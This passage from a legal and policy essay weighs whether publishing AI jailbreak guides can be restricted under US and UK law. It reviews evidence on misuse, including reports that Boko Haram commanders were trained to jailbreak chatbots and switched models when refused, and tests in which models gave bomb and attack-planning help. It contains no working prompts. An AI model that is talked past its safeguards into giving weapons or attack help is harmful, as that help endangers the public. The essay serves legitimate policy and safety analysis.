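A law on jailbreak prompts would also be harder to draft than one on gun files. The Third Circuit rejected a complaint that New Jersey's law was too vague, partly because the law covers only a narrow category of digital files with a specific function. A jailbreak can be a joke, a poem or a sentence in a novel. It may work on one model and fail on another, or stop working after an update. A ban on any text that "may be used" to bypass a safeguard would leave writers unsure what was illegal, so a legislature would need to specify the models, the harms and what the writer must have known.

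### Volokh's test for crime-facilitating speech

The existing exceptions do not cover instructions that help criminals if the author has no criminal purpose. Volokh calls speech that helps criminals "crime-facilitating speech," a category that includes bomb manuals, thrillers with realistic crimes, articles on software flaws and newspaper stories that name a witness. In 2004 he observed that the Supreme Court had never directly addressed the general problem. The Court has since addressed intentional help in *Hansen*, but not help given without that intent.

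Volokh would protect crime-facilitating speech unless it meets one of three conditions:

1. The speaker says it to a few people whom the speaker knows are likely to use it for a crime.
2. It belongs to one of the few kinds of speech that have almost no lawful use, such as other people's computer passwords.
3. It could cause extraordinarily serious harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it also has lawful uses.

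The author's purpose matters much less under this test than under section 842(p). Purpose is hard to prove, and a jury may guess at it from the author's politics. A recipe is also just as useful to a bomber whether its author hoped for a bombing or merely expected one. *The Freedom of Speech and Bad Purposes* (Volokh, 2019) argues more generally that speech should not lose its protection because of the speaker's supposed motives.

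For jailbreaks, the third condition matters most. It would protect a hobbyist who posts a way to make a chatbot write insults or even simple malware, but perhaps not one who posts a jailbreak that gives a novice competent help with a pandemic virus. A court would need evidence that the help was real. The jailbreak is also a step further from harm than a virus recipe. Volokh's examples suggest that he meant the condition to be met rarely, and a jailbreak that gives only general textbook information would fall far short of meeting it.

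*A Test for Criminally Instructional Speech*, a 2005 note in the *Virginia Law Review*, criticises courts for relying on incitement and favours starting from the law on aiding and abetting. That approach fits *Rice* and *Hansen* better. It would also let the reckless hobbyist escape liability, however dangerous the jailbreak, because a person who does not care what readers do has not set out to help them commit a crime.

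Courts have not adopted Volokh's test, and the third condition may be hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's refusal in *Stevens* to create exceptions by weighing the value of speech against its harms. The government might do better to use the same facts to show, under strict scrutiny, that a narrow law is necessary.

### Salib's argument about AI outputs

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's outputs are no one's protected speech. The model has no constitutional rights. Its developer does, but the developer has built a system that can produce almost any text, and neither chooses nor knows what it will produce in a particular conversation. The user expresses something by asking a question, but the answer is not the user's expression. Salib concludes that laws on dangerous outputs should usually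 face less than strict scrutiny.

Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson disagree. They have argued that the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information, and that developers shape their models' answers through training. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech.

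If Salib is right, the government could more easily require developers to block instructions for chemical weapons. But his argument does not settle whether a jailbreak guide is protected, because a person writes the guide, chooses what it says and addresses it to other people. A guide also does not lose protection merely because it leads to something unprotected, just as a book about bombs is usually speech even though a bomb is not.

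First Amendment protection for a guide written by an AI system could depend on how people are involved in sharing it. A person who selects a machine-written prompt and posts it with comments is probably speaking, much as an anthology editor does. The case for protection is much weaker for a tool that generates prompts and sends them to a chatbot without anyone reading them.

### How the five kinds of publication would fare

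The First Amendment most clearly allows punishment for privately coaching people who are planning a crime. It would not protect a coach who knows that a particular student wants to build a bomb and teaches that student how to get the design from a chatbot. Section 842(p) probably covers the lesson, as does ordinary accomplice law if the student goes ahead and the coach meant to help. The law on terrorist groups covers training for Boko Haram even without proof of a specific plot. Volokh, who would protect more instructions than most prosecutors want, also makes an exception for such private coaching.

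The First Amendment almost as certainly protects a research paper that describes a weakness but withholds the prompts. The author has no criminal purpose, the paper contributes to a public debate, and no exception applies. Courts have been reluctant to suppress even publications that are much more practical. In *Chicago Lock Co. v. Fanberg* (1982), the Ninth Circuit refused to stop two locksmiths from publishing a manual that let readers make keys from the serial numbers on locks.

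A manual that pairs a jailbreak with a specified crime would probably be unprotected if its text or marketing showed that the author wanted to help criminals. *Rice* directly supports this conclusion, but it binds only federal courts in the Fourth Circuit, and the publisher in that case had conceded that it intended to help criminals, which is the hardest point to prove. A warning that the manual is for education only would make the case less certain, though a jury need not believe it. The manual must also describe an actual crime. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that only appeared to show children, so the legality of a guide to generating sexual images with AI could depend on whether the images are obscene or depict a real child.

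The government has a good chance of defending a ban on selling automated jailbreaking tools. *Corley* and the *Green* rulings suggest that a court would apply intermediate scrutiny if the law concerned what the tool does. But those cases involved copyright, and a tool that only writes English prompts is closer to speech than one that decrypts a film, so a court could treat it differently. A law without an exception for safety testing would be easier to attack, because it would also cover tools like FAR.AI's, which exist to find weaknesses before criminals do.

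The law is least clear when someone openly posts a working jailbreak prompt without criminal purpose. A ban on all such posts would probably fail, because it would cover harmless pranks along with dangerous jailbreaks. A narrower law might survive, such as one that covers only unrepaired jailbreaks that the publisher knows give substantial help with weapons capable of mass killing. It could also allow private reports to developers and governments, and stop applying once the developer has had a reasonable time to act. Even then, the government would need to show that the jailbreak gave readers something they could not easily get elsewhere. Judges might still reject such a law, and their decision may depend on whether a published jailbreak has hurt anyone by then.

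## What UK law already prohibits

UK law restricts instructions more directly than US law does. Merely possessing some kinds of instructions is a crime, even for people who mean no harm, and courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for restricting speech. None of these laws mentions jailbreaks. Whether one covers a guide depends mostly on which crime the guide would help someone commit.

These are the main offences, with the maximum sentence for the most serious cases:

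| Law | What it forbids | What the accused must know or intend | Main defences | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious Crime Act 2015, section 69 | Possessing guidance on sexually abusing children | No harmful intent needed | Legitimate reason; no knowledge of the contents; unrequested and not kept for long | 3 years |
| Sexual Offences Act 2003, section 46A (new in 2026) | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images | A possessor need not intend to use it | Fighting crime; no knowledge or suspicion; unrequested and not kept for long | 5 years |
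| Terrorism Act 2000, section 54 | Giving instruction in guns, explosives or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | No terrorist intent needed | A purpose wholly unconnected with terrorism | Life |
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Collecting, possessing or viewing online information useful to a terrorist | Awareness of the kind of information | Reasonable excuse | 15 years |
| Terrorism Act 2006, section 2 | Spreading publications that encourage terrorism or help with it | Intent or recklessness | For some charges of encouragement, clearly not endorsing the material | 15 years |
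| Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining articles for hacking | Intent or, for suppliers, belief that hacking is likely | None specified | 2 years |
| Serious Crime Act 2007, sections 44 to 46 | Encouraging or assisting a crime | Intent to help, or belief that the crime will happen and the act will help | Acting reasonably | Usually the same as for the crime |

### Manuals on abusing children

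The closest precedent for a ban on jailbreak guides is the offence of possessing a "paedophile manual", under section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015. The offence covers any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. An item can be anything that records information, including a printed book or a file on a phone. According to a government *Fact sheet* on the Act, the National Crime Agency had drawn attention to detailed written advice that was then legal to possess.

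Prosecutors don't have to show that the owner planned to abuse a child. The accused must prove any defence, such as a legitimate reason for having the item. The main check on weak or unfair cases is that the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to any prosecution in England and Wales.

The 2015 definition excluded guidance on making pseudo-photographs, which are images that look like photographs but may be computer-generated. They include most realistic AI images. The definition also excluded guidance on making "prohibited images", which include some drawings and cartoons. Possessing instructions for making a realistic AI image of child abuse was therefore not a crime, although making the image already was.

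The Internet Watch Foundation campaigned to close the gap. When the government announced that it would do so, IWF (2025) explained that no specific offence covered manuals on misusing legitimate image generators in this way. Childlight (2025), a child-safety research institute, found the same gap in a review of UK law, and no legislation in Scotland on paedophile manuals of any kind.

Section 75 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the offence to guidance on "creating CSA [child sexual abuse] images". Section 76 creates a similar offence for Scotland, also with a maximum sentence of three years. Parliament has therefore accepted that possessing a guide to misusing an AI system can be a crime in itself.

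The extension, though, covers a guide only if it gives advice on abusing children or making abuse images. Someone who explains how to bypass an image model's filters and says nothing about children probably hasn't given such advice, even if some readers use the method to make abuse images.

A possession offence is also easier to justify for instructions for making abuse images than for jailbreaks in general, which have many lawful uses. Hardly anyone outside the police, child-protection work or research has a good reason to own such instructions.

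### Generators of abuse images

The 2026 Act creates a separate offence for the tools that make these images. The UK government says the target is offenders who adapt ordinary AI models to produce abuse images, sometimes to sell the adapted models at a large profit. It also says the offence will not criminalise AI developers whose models other people misuse.

The Act's text, as published by the UK government, covers more than adapted models. Section 72 applies to any "thing" that someone has made or adapted for creating abuse images or "facilitating" their creation. A thing includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". A prompt written to make an image model produce abuse images is information in electronic form made to facilitate their creation. On a literal reading, the person who wrote it and anyone who kept a copy could face up to five years in prison, two years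 more than the maximum for possessing a manual. A general jailbreak should fall outside the offence because its author did not make it for that purpose.

People who fight crime have a defence, as do the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, when doing their official work. A website that unknowingly hosts a generator is not liable if it removes the generator promptly after finding out. The section has no general exception for research.

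This creates a problem for anyone who wants to test a model's safeguards, since a test may involve possessing an illegal generator. The Act's technology testing defence is meant to help by letting the Secretary of State permit relevant organisations to possess image generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what the models can do to prevent future crime. An independent researcher without permission would have to prove that the work was for preventing, detecting or investigating crime. The defence suits established charities and companies better than the freelance testers who find many jailbreaks.

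Another new offence, in section 77, applies to people who run, maintain or moderate an online service with intent to facilitate child sexual abuse. It carries up to ten years in prison. It could cover the administrator of a forum where offenders exchange guides, but not a company that is unaware of what its users are doing.

In late August 2026 the published Act still marked all these offences as not yet in force. The Act became law on 29 April, but the UK government decides when most of it takes effect, including the extension of section 69 and the generator offence in England and Wales. Scottish ministers set the date for Scotland's versions, and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice sets the date for its own generator offence. By October the UK government had made a third set of regulations bringing parts of the Act into force, but it is unclear whether those parts include these offences.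 Until the extension takes effect, section 69 does not cover a guide that deals only with AI-generated images. Someone who supplies such a guide may still be guilty of assisting the crime of making the images.

### Information useful to a terrorist

Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 is broader than the law on abuse manuals. It applies to information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, which could include a train timetable or street map if courts read the section literally.

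The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, narrowed the offence in *R v G* (2009). It held that the information must by its nature be designed to give practical help with terrorism, so that having it calls for an explanation. Everyday information doesn't count, even if a terrorist would find it useful. The accused must also have known they had the item and what kind of information it contained.

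But the prosecution does not need to prove a terrorist purpose. One defendant, known as G, suffered from schizophrenia and had collected information about explosives while in custody. He said he had done it to wind up the prison staff. The Lords held that this could not be a reasonable excuse, because an excuse must be objectively reasonable, not just genuine.

The accused has a lighter burden of proof than under section 69. Once there is enough evidence to raise a reasonable excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

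In 2019 Parliament extended section 58 to people who view such information online without saving it. The original bill would have required at least three viewings, but the final Act requires only one. Parliament also specified that reasonable excuses can include journalism, academic research, and having had no reason to believe that the document contained such information.

A jailbreak prompt that mentions no weapon or attack would probably fall outside section 58, because the test in *R v G* is the nature of the information itself. Somebody who saves a chatbot's instructions for building a bomb, however, has a record of the kind the section covers, even though no human wrote it. Reading the instructions on screen may also be covered, although no court is known to have decided whether a reply generated for one user is a "document or record" that the user has viewed online.

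That puts people who test safeguards at some risk. A university researcher can point to the exception for academic research. A hobbyist can offer another excuse, because the list of excuses isn't exhaustive, but G's case shows that courts will reject a poor one. Testers can reduce the risk by stopping once the model has clearly begun to comply and by not keeping harmful answers they don't need.

Section 54 of the same Act covers instruction in making or using explosives and weapons of mass destruction, whether it is given to one person or made available to everyone. The accused can raise an innocent purpose as a defence, whereas the US offence of teaching bomb-making requires criminal intent or knowledge. A jailbreaker who posts a model's complete instructions for a nerve agent, to prove that the jailbreak works, could therefore have to justify doing so in court. The jailbreak prompt alone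 is less likely to count as instruction in making a weapon.

Section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to spread a terrorist publication if the sender intends to encourage or assist terrorism, or is reckless about whether that will happen. A publication qualifies if it encourages terrorism, or if it is useful to terrorists and at least some of its recipients are likely to understand that helping terrorists is its main purpose.

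Liability under this section depends heavily on context. A universal jailbreak posted on a forum for AI enthusiasts would rarely appear to be meant mainly for terrorists. The same text might if someone reposted it in a private channel for extremists with a note suggesting how to use it in an attack. That person could commit the offence even if the original author had not.

The case of Terence Brown shows that a publisher can break these laws without supporting terrorism. Brown sold CDs of bomb-making instructions and similar material, much of it already available online, to make money. A jury convicted him in 2011 of offences that included collecting the information and selling it. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions and rejected his argument that he was exercising his right to free expression. An American court might have treated the same business quite differently unless prosecutors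 could show that Brown meant to help criminals.

### Whether a prompt is a hacking tool

Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, in force since 2008, is the UK's version of the hacking-tool offence in the Budapest Convention. It prohibits making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply an "article" intending it to be used for hacking. It also prohibits obtaining one in order to hack or to supply it for hacking.

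An article includes "any program or data held in electronic form". A prompt saved in a text file is data, so it can be an article even though it's written in plain English. But the section applies only if the intended or likely use is an offence under the Act, such as gaining unauthorised access to a computer or impairing its operation. A jailbreak that gets a model to write working attack code could assist with those crimes, but one that gets it to explain how to make a poison could not, unless jailbreaking the model is itself unauthorised access to the developer's computers.

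No UK court is known to have decided that question. Access is unauthorised if the user lacks permission for access "of the kind in question", so the arguments would probably resemble those over the US hacking law.

Two older cases give some guidance. In 1997 the High Court held that two police officers had not broken the Act by getting details from the police computer for private purposes. In 1999 the House of Lords criticised part of that reasoning in a case about an American Express employee who was allowed to open certain customer accounts but had looked at others. The Lords held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same type. An ordinary jailbreaker seems closer to the police officers, while one who made an AI agent reveal another customer's files would be closer to the employee.

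Researchers object most to the rule for suppliers. Someone who supplies an article commits the offence if they believe it is "likely to be used" for hacking, even if they hope it won't be. Anyone who publishes a popular security tool can expect some misuse. The section does not specify how probable misuse must be, or how to treat a tool with thousands of lawful users and a few criminal ones. Parliament also included no defence for research.

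In its published guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service, which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, asks prosecutors to consider whether the maker developed the article solely for computer crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it lawfully. These factors help the makers of established tools more than someone who posts a jailbreak on the day a model launches, because that jailbreak has no record of lawful use. The guidance doesn't bind the courts.

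In 2018, Goncalo Esteves received a two-year sentence after admitting computer misuse offences and money laundering. He had sold tools for hiding malicious software from antivirus programs, and had run a website where customers could check whether antivirus programs still detected it. A paid service that gets requests for attack code past an AI model's classifiers would be a similar business.

Security companies and researchers have campaigned for a public-interest defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was looking at a defence for people who find and share flaws, provided they met certain safeguards. Such a defence would suit coordinated disclosure but might do little to protect someone who posted a jailbreak before telling the developer.

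The Fraud Act 2006 contains a similar offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. It applies to anyone who makes or supplies an article, including electronic data, knowing that it is designed for use in fraud or intending somebody to use it that way. A prompt designed to make a chatbot write fake messages from a bank could qualify. Possessing an article for use in fraud is also a crime and carries a maximum sentence of five years.

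### Helping with a crime that may never happen

The UK has no special ban on owning a guide to poisoning a relative or robbing a shop. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Serious Crime Act 2007 can still make the author or supplier guilty of encouraging or assisting the crime. It creates three offences:

- intentionally encouraging or assisting a crime (section 44);
- doing something that could encourage or assist a crime, believing that the crime will happen and that the act will help or encourage it (section 45);
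- doing something that could encourage or assist several crimes, believing that at least one will happen and that the act will help or encourage it, without needing to know which (section 46).

A person can be guilty of assisting a crime that never takes place. For example, a man who gives a jailbreak to a friend who wants to poison someone can be guilty even if the model refuses to answer or the friend decides not to go ahead. US law on aiding and abetting would require prosecutors to show that somebody had committed the crime, though other US offences might apply.

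Section 46 fits a universal jailbreak better than the other two offences do, because such a jailbreak may help one reader write malware and another build a weapon. But the jailbreak's author must believe that a crime will happen, not just that one might. Under section 44, people do not intend a result merely because it was foreseeable. A hobbyist who gave no thought to what readers would do is therefore hard to convict, unless messages or earlier incidents show that the hobbyist knew criminals were using the prompts.

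The accused has a defence to all three offences if they prove that they acted reasonably in the circumstances they knew about or reasonably believed existed. The court must consider how serious the expected crime was, what purpose the accused claims to have had, and any authority they claim to have acted under. A researcher who sent a jailbreak to the developer and a government safety body would be unlikely to be prosecuted, and would have a strong defence if they were. The defence would be weaker for someone who posted a jailbreak for biological weapons to win an argument about whose model was safest.

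### Article 10 and the car immobiliser paper

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and share information, and the Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely on it in UK courts. Any restriction on this freedom must have a clear basis in law and serve a listed aim, such as protecting national security, preventing crime, protecting health or keeping confidential information secret. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", meaning it must answer a pressing social need and go no further than that need justifies.

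Judges consider how much the restriction would achieve, whether a milder one would be enough, and how valuable the speech is. They give political debate and journalism more weight than instructions for a crime. US courts start from a strong presumption against most laws that target content, whereas Article 10 leads courts more directly to weigh the speech against the aim of the restriction. If an Act of Parliament fails the test, UK courts can interpret it more narrowly where the wording allows. Otherwise the higher courts can declare it incompatible with the Convention, but it stays in force unless the government or Parliament changes it.

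The High Court carried out this balancing exercise in *Volkswagen v Garcia* (2013). Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto with two researchers at Radboud University, the Dutch university that had defeated NXP five years earlier. Volkswagen and other manufacturers used Megamos Crypto in immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without the right key. The researchers told the chip's maker about the weaknesses in November 2012 and planned to present their paper at a security conference in Washington in August 2013.

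Volkswagen and a Thales group company with an interest in the system's secret algorithm sued for breach of confidence. The researchers had worked out the algorithm from software sold with a device for programming car keys. Volkswagen argued that the software's makers had probably obtained the algorithm improperly and that the researchers should have realised this. It was willing to let them publish a version without the most sensitive details, but they refused.

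On 25 June Mr Justice Birss granted a temporary injunction. Under the Human Rights Act, a court generally cannot stop publication before trial unless the claimant is likely to win, and he thought Volkswagen was. He accepted that academic free speech was very valuable and that the public had an interest in knowing about weak car security, but he gave more weight to the risk that the paper would help criminals steal cars. He also criticised the researchers for taking too little care over where the software had come from.

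The case never went to trial. After negotiations with Volkswagen, the researchers presented the paper in August 2015, two years late and with one sentence removed.

The Dutch and English judges both applied Article 10 but reached opposite results, partly because the researchers' information came from different sources. The team in the NXP case had analysed the chip itself, whereas Garcia's team relied on somebody else's software with a doubtful history. The Dutch judge also blamed the danger on NXP for making a defective chip, while Birss put more emphasis on what criminals could do with the paper.

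Both judges had to consider products that would take years to replace. Jailbreaks can often be fixed faster, so a UK court would have less reason to block publication for two years. It might still grant a short injunction if the jailbreak gave real help with mass-casualty weapons.

The developer would still need a legal claim, and breach of confidence would often fail because someone who discovers a jailbreak by trying different prompts has not taken anyone's secret. The developer would have a much stronger claim against a bounty programme participant who has signed a confidentiality agreement, or an employee who leaks how a classifier works.

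### What remains lawful

UK law is strictest on private coaching. Someone who teaches another person to jailbreak a model, knowing that person is planning an attack, could be guilty of assisting the planned crime even if the attack never happens. If the teacher knows the pupil is planning terrorism, the teacher could also be guilty of training for terrorism, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

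The law on a manual that combines a jailbreak with instructions for a crime depends on the crime. Possession alone can be illegal if the manual gives practical help with terrorism or, once the 2026 extension is in force, with making AI images of child abuse. For hacking and fraud, prosecutors must prove what the owner or supplier intended, knew or believed. A manual on using a chatbot to plan a burglary is generally legal to own and read, although its author could be guilty of assisting burglars.

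Purpose is a more pressing question for automated tools. FAR.AI's testing toolkit should be lawful to build and use with permission. A seller who offered the same software to criminals for writing malware would risk prosecution under the Computer Misuse Act, and one who sold it to scammers would risk prosecution under the Fraud Act. A seller who advertises it to the general public and suspects some misuse is harder to classify, because of the doubt over "likely to be used".

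Posting a working jailbreak prompt publicly is often lawful, at least if the author neither intends a crime nor believes that one will follow. The legal risk is higher if the prompt is designed to write attack code, because a supplier can commit an offence just by believing that the code is likely to be used for hacking. A prompt designed to produce child abuse images may fall under the new generator offence. Posting the model's harmful answers as proof that the prompt works also increases the risk, since the answers may be illegal even if the prompt isn't.

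A research paper that describes a weakness and withholds the prompts is almost always lawful, provided the researchers have not misused confidential information. People can also discuss jailbreaks, publish success rates, report findings to developers and criticise weak safeguards. Teachers can usually demonstrate a jailbreak with a harmless request.

Illegal guides can also be removed without a prosecution. Childlight notes that the Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media companies to remove illegal content, so platforms do some of the enforcement when an author is anonymous or abroad. This duty does not cover guides that merely embarrass an AI company.

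For those who want restrictions, the clearest gap in UK law concerns people who post a universal jailbreak for a leading model to get attention and don't care what readers do with it. Parliament could make possessing such a jailbreak a crime, as it did with abuse manuals, but every safety tester, security teacher and curious student who kept a copy would then need a defence. A narrow publication offence, like the one that might survive in the US, would affect far fewer of them and be easier to justify under Article 10.

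## What publication does to misuse and to repairs

A narrow law against publishing jailbreaks would protect people only if published guides cause more harm than they prevent. Nobody appears to have measured this directly. Developers could count how often users try a jailbreak before and after someone posts it, since every attempt on a hosted model passes through their servers. No developer is known to publish such counts. The available evidence comes from former terrorists, journalists' tests, a large laboratory trial and two decades of research on software flaws.

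### Jailbreak training in Boko Haram

The best evidence that terrorists use jailbreaks comes from Nigeria. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a study based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two rival factions. One of them, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), is aligned with the Islamic State (ISIS). According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices, plan attacks and review them afterwards.

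Former ISWAP members said that foreign operatives had trained selected commanders in person several times between 2023 and 2025. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The trainers provided laptops and explained how to prompt and jailbreak the models. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, Chow (2026) relays a former commander's account of a workshop where dozens of members sat around a big screen while outsiders they called "the white guys" coached them. Chow describes the trainers as "likely" members of the ISIS network.

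Some of the training took place online, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, and ISIS also supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions. Both factions then set up AI teams of five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves and had to send their questions to a commander or the team. When a model refused to answer, the team tried another model or asked the trainers for help. One former commander said, "Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions."

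A ban on public guides would probably have changed little of this. People who train terrorists in insurgent camps are already breaking the law, and another offence would not have deterred them. The trainers also gave the commanders help that no guide contains, including accounts, equipment and someone to ask when a model refused. One commander described a bypass so simple that many users could have thought of it themselves.

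It is unclear where the trainers learned their methods. If they copied them from public guides, an effective ban in 2023 might have slowed them down. But a group with foreign backers needs public guides much less than a lone attacker, who has no trainer to ask and must find a jailbreak online or invent one. The interviews are therefore good evidence that an organised group can manage without public guides, but they provide little evidence about individuals.

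The interviews are also better evidence of what the fighters did than of how much AI helped them. Former members may misremember or exaggerate. Juelich does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible, though interviewees repeatedly described practical gains, including more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISWAP used AI to work out how to jump over trenches on motorcycles, and that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

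In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, said that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Both views are compatible with Juelich's findings, since a group can become steadily more dangerous without doing anything new.

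Most of the AI use in the study dates from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved significantly since then. Recent tests are only partly reassuring. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites a November 2026 report in which investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the US government's auditor, got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. ASIS International also cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, in which models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. Users don't need a jailbreak guide when a model answers their dangerous questions directly.

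### Forums, Telegram and a BBC test

Offenders also exchange methods online, but there is less evidence of this. France 24 reports that before Juelich's interviews, researchers had mostly inferred jihadists' use of AI from traces in internet forums and Telegram groups, and thought jihadists used it largely for propaganda, disinformation and recruitment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. The guide the UK government cites in support of its new offences, on making child abuse images, circulated on dark-web forums.

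These cases show that criminals share what works, but not how many crimes followed or whether the people involved could have committed them without help. A ban would have the least effect in closed forums, whose members already discuss serious crimes under false names. It would work better on open websites, where an unstable or merely curious person is more likely to come across a guide.

The clearest evidence that public techniques can produce dangerous answers comes from journalists. *BBC Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the BBC used such techniques to get versions of Grok and Gemini to explain how to build a pipe bomb. A licensed explosives specialist followed the instructions and detonated the resulting device at a controlled site.

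The BBC's test counters the common objection that jailbroken models give answers too poor to use. It is weaker evidence of uplift. The specialist already knew how to handle explosives, so the test did not show that a novice would have succeeded. It also did not show that the chatbots gave better help than an ordinary web search.

A ban introduced now would also leave many techniques in circulation. FAR.AI built its universal jailbreaks mostly from published techniques, and one more guide to a poorly defended model adds little to what is already public. A law aimed at new guides would have most of its effect on guides to models that resist all the known techniques, because those guides add much more.

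### A laboratory trial of uplift

Someone who jailbreaks a model still has to act on the answer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps people do that in biology, where it may be hardest. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

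The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody told them which procedures or materials to use.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, most notably growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% without AI. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

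The trial bears directly on jailbreak guides because the models ran without their safety classifiers, which gave participants roughly the access they would have had after a successful jailbreak. A guide cannot give its reader more help than the model can provide without its safeguards. If the models gave novices only modest help in the laboratory, any guide to jailbreaking those models could have added only a modest amount at most.

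A better jailbreak would not have solved the participants' main difficulties either. The models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching. Heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells than lighter users.

But the trial does not show that AI made no difference. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The AI group also got further on average, with more completions than the other group on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that partial progress into success.

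Other features of the trial could bias its results in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not face the difficulty of obtaining materials secretly, as a real attacker would. But they had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study the tasks outside their sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

The trial's biggest limitation is the age of its models. It began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The results are strong evidence that no jailbreak in mid-2025 could have turned a beginner into a competent virologist. They are weak evidence about what a jailbroken model could do for a beginner today, and they provide no evidence about hacking, where the model can write the attack code itself.

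### Models that need no jailbreak

A guide's effect also depends on what its readers could get elsewhere. People have altered open-weight models to stop them refusing requests, as the House demonstration in April 2026 showed. Someone who downloads an altered model does not need a guide and has no account that could be banned. No developer can detect the misuse or repair the model afterwards.

Even unaltered open-weight models are usually easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies (2025) put them at 15 times easier in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing. If an open model gives a would-be poisoner the same help as a leading closed model, publishing a jailbreak for the closed one adds little except convenience. Anthropic made a similar argument about the Fable 5 jailbreak when it found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws.

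But convenience may matter a great deal. Running a powerful model privately takes expensive hardware and some technical skill, while a commercial chatbot works in any browser. Boko Haram's trainers had money and expertise, yet they taught commanders to use commercial chatbots. CSIS expects terrorist groups to rely on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms. A copy-and-paste prompt is most useful to the people least able to set up an altered model.

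Leading closed models still matter during the few months before open ones catch up, so a restriction would be most useful soon after the release of a model with new and dangerous abilities.

Davies also found that developers defend some subjects much better than others. Testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A published jailbreak spares its readers that work, so a guide to bypassing the biological safeguards saves them far more effort than a guide to bypassing the others. As jailbreaks take longer to find, each working guide becomes more valuable to an attacker and harder to replace when it stops working.

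But highly capable models aren't always well defended. In the same tests, differences in models' capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvements to investment in safeguards, not to greater intelligence. A law that applied only to well-defended models could therefore miss a powerful model whose developer had neglected its safeguards, while a law that applied to models with particular dangerous abilities would still cover it.

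### Whether publication speeds up software patches

Supporters of free publication say that companies fix flaws faster when the public knows about them. The best-known evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), which combined records from the coordination centre CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. It found that disclosure made companies 137% more likely to release a patch, and that publishing a flaw immediately brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

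They also found that companies responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. CERT/CC's good communication with companies and its analysis of the flaws may explain the difference. If so, a competent go-between can speed up a repair without anyone publishing the details, and the finding supports coordinated disclosure as much as full disclosure.

The data are old and open to argument. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 had remained unpatched and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds repairs. Such a simple comparison can mislead, because people may report the most dangerous flaws privately, and Arora and colleagues found that companies patch severe flaws faster anyway. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to assume that the 29-day figure holds generally, especially for a different kind of product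 two decades later.

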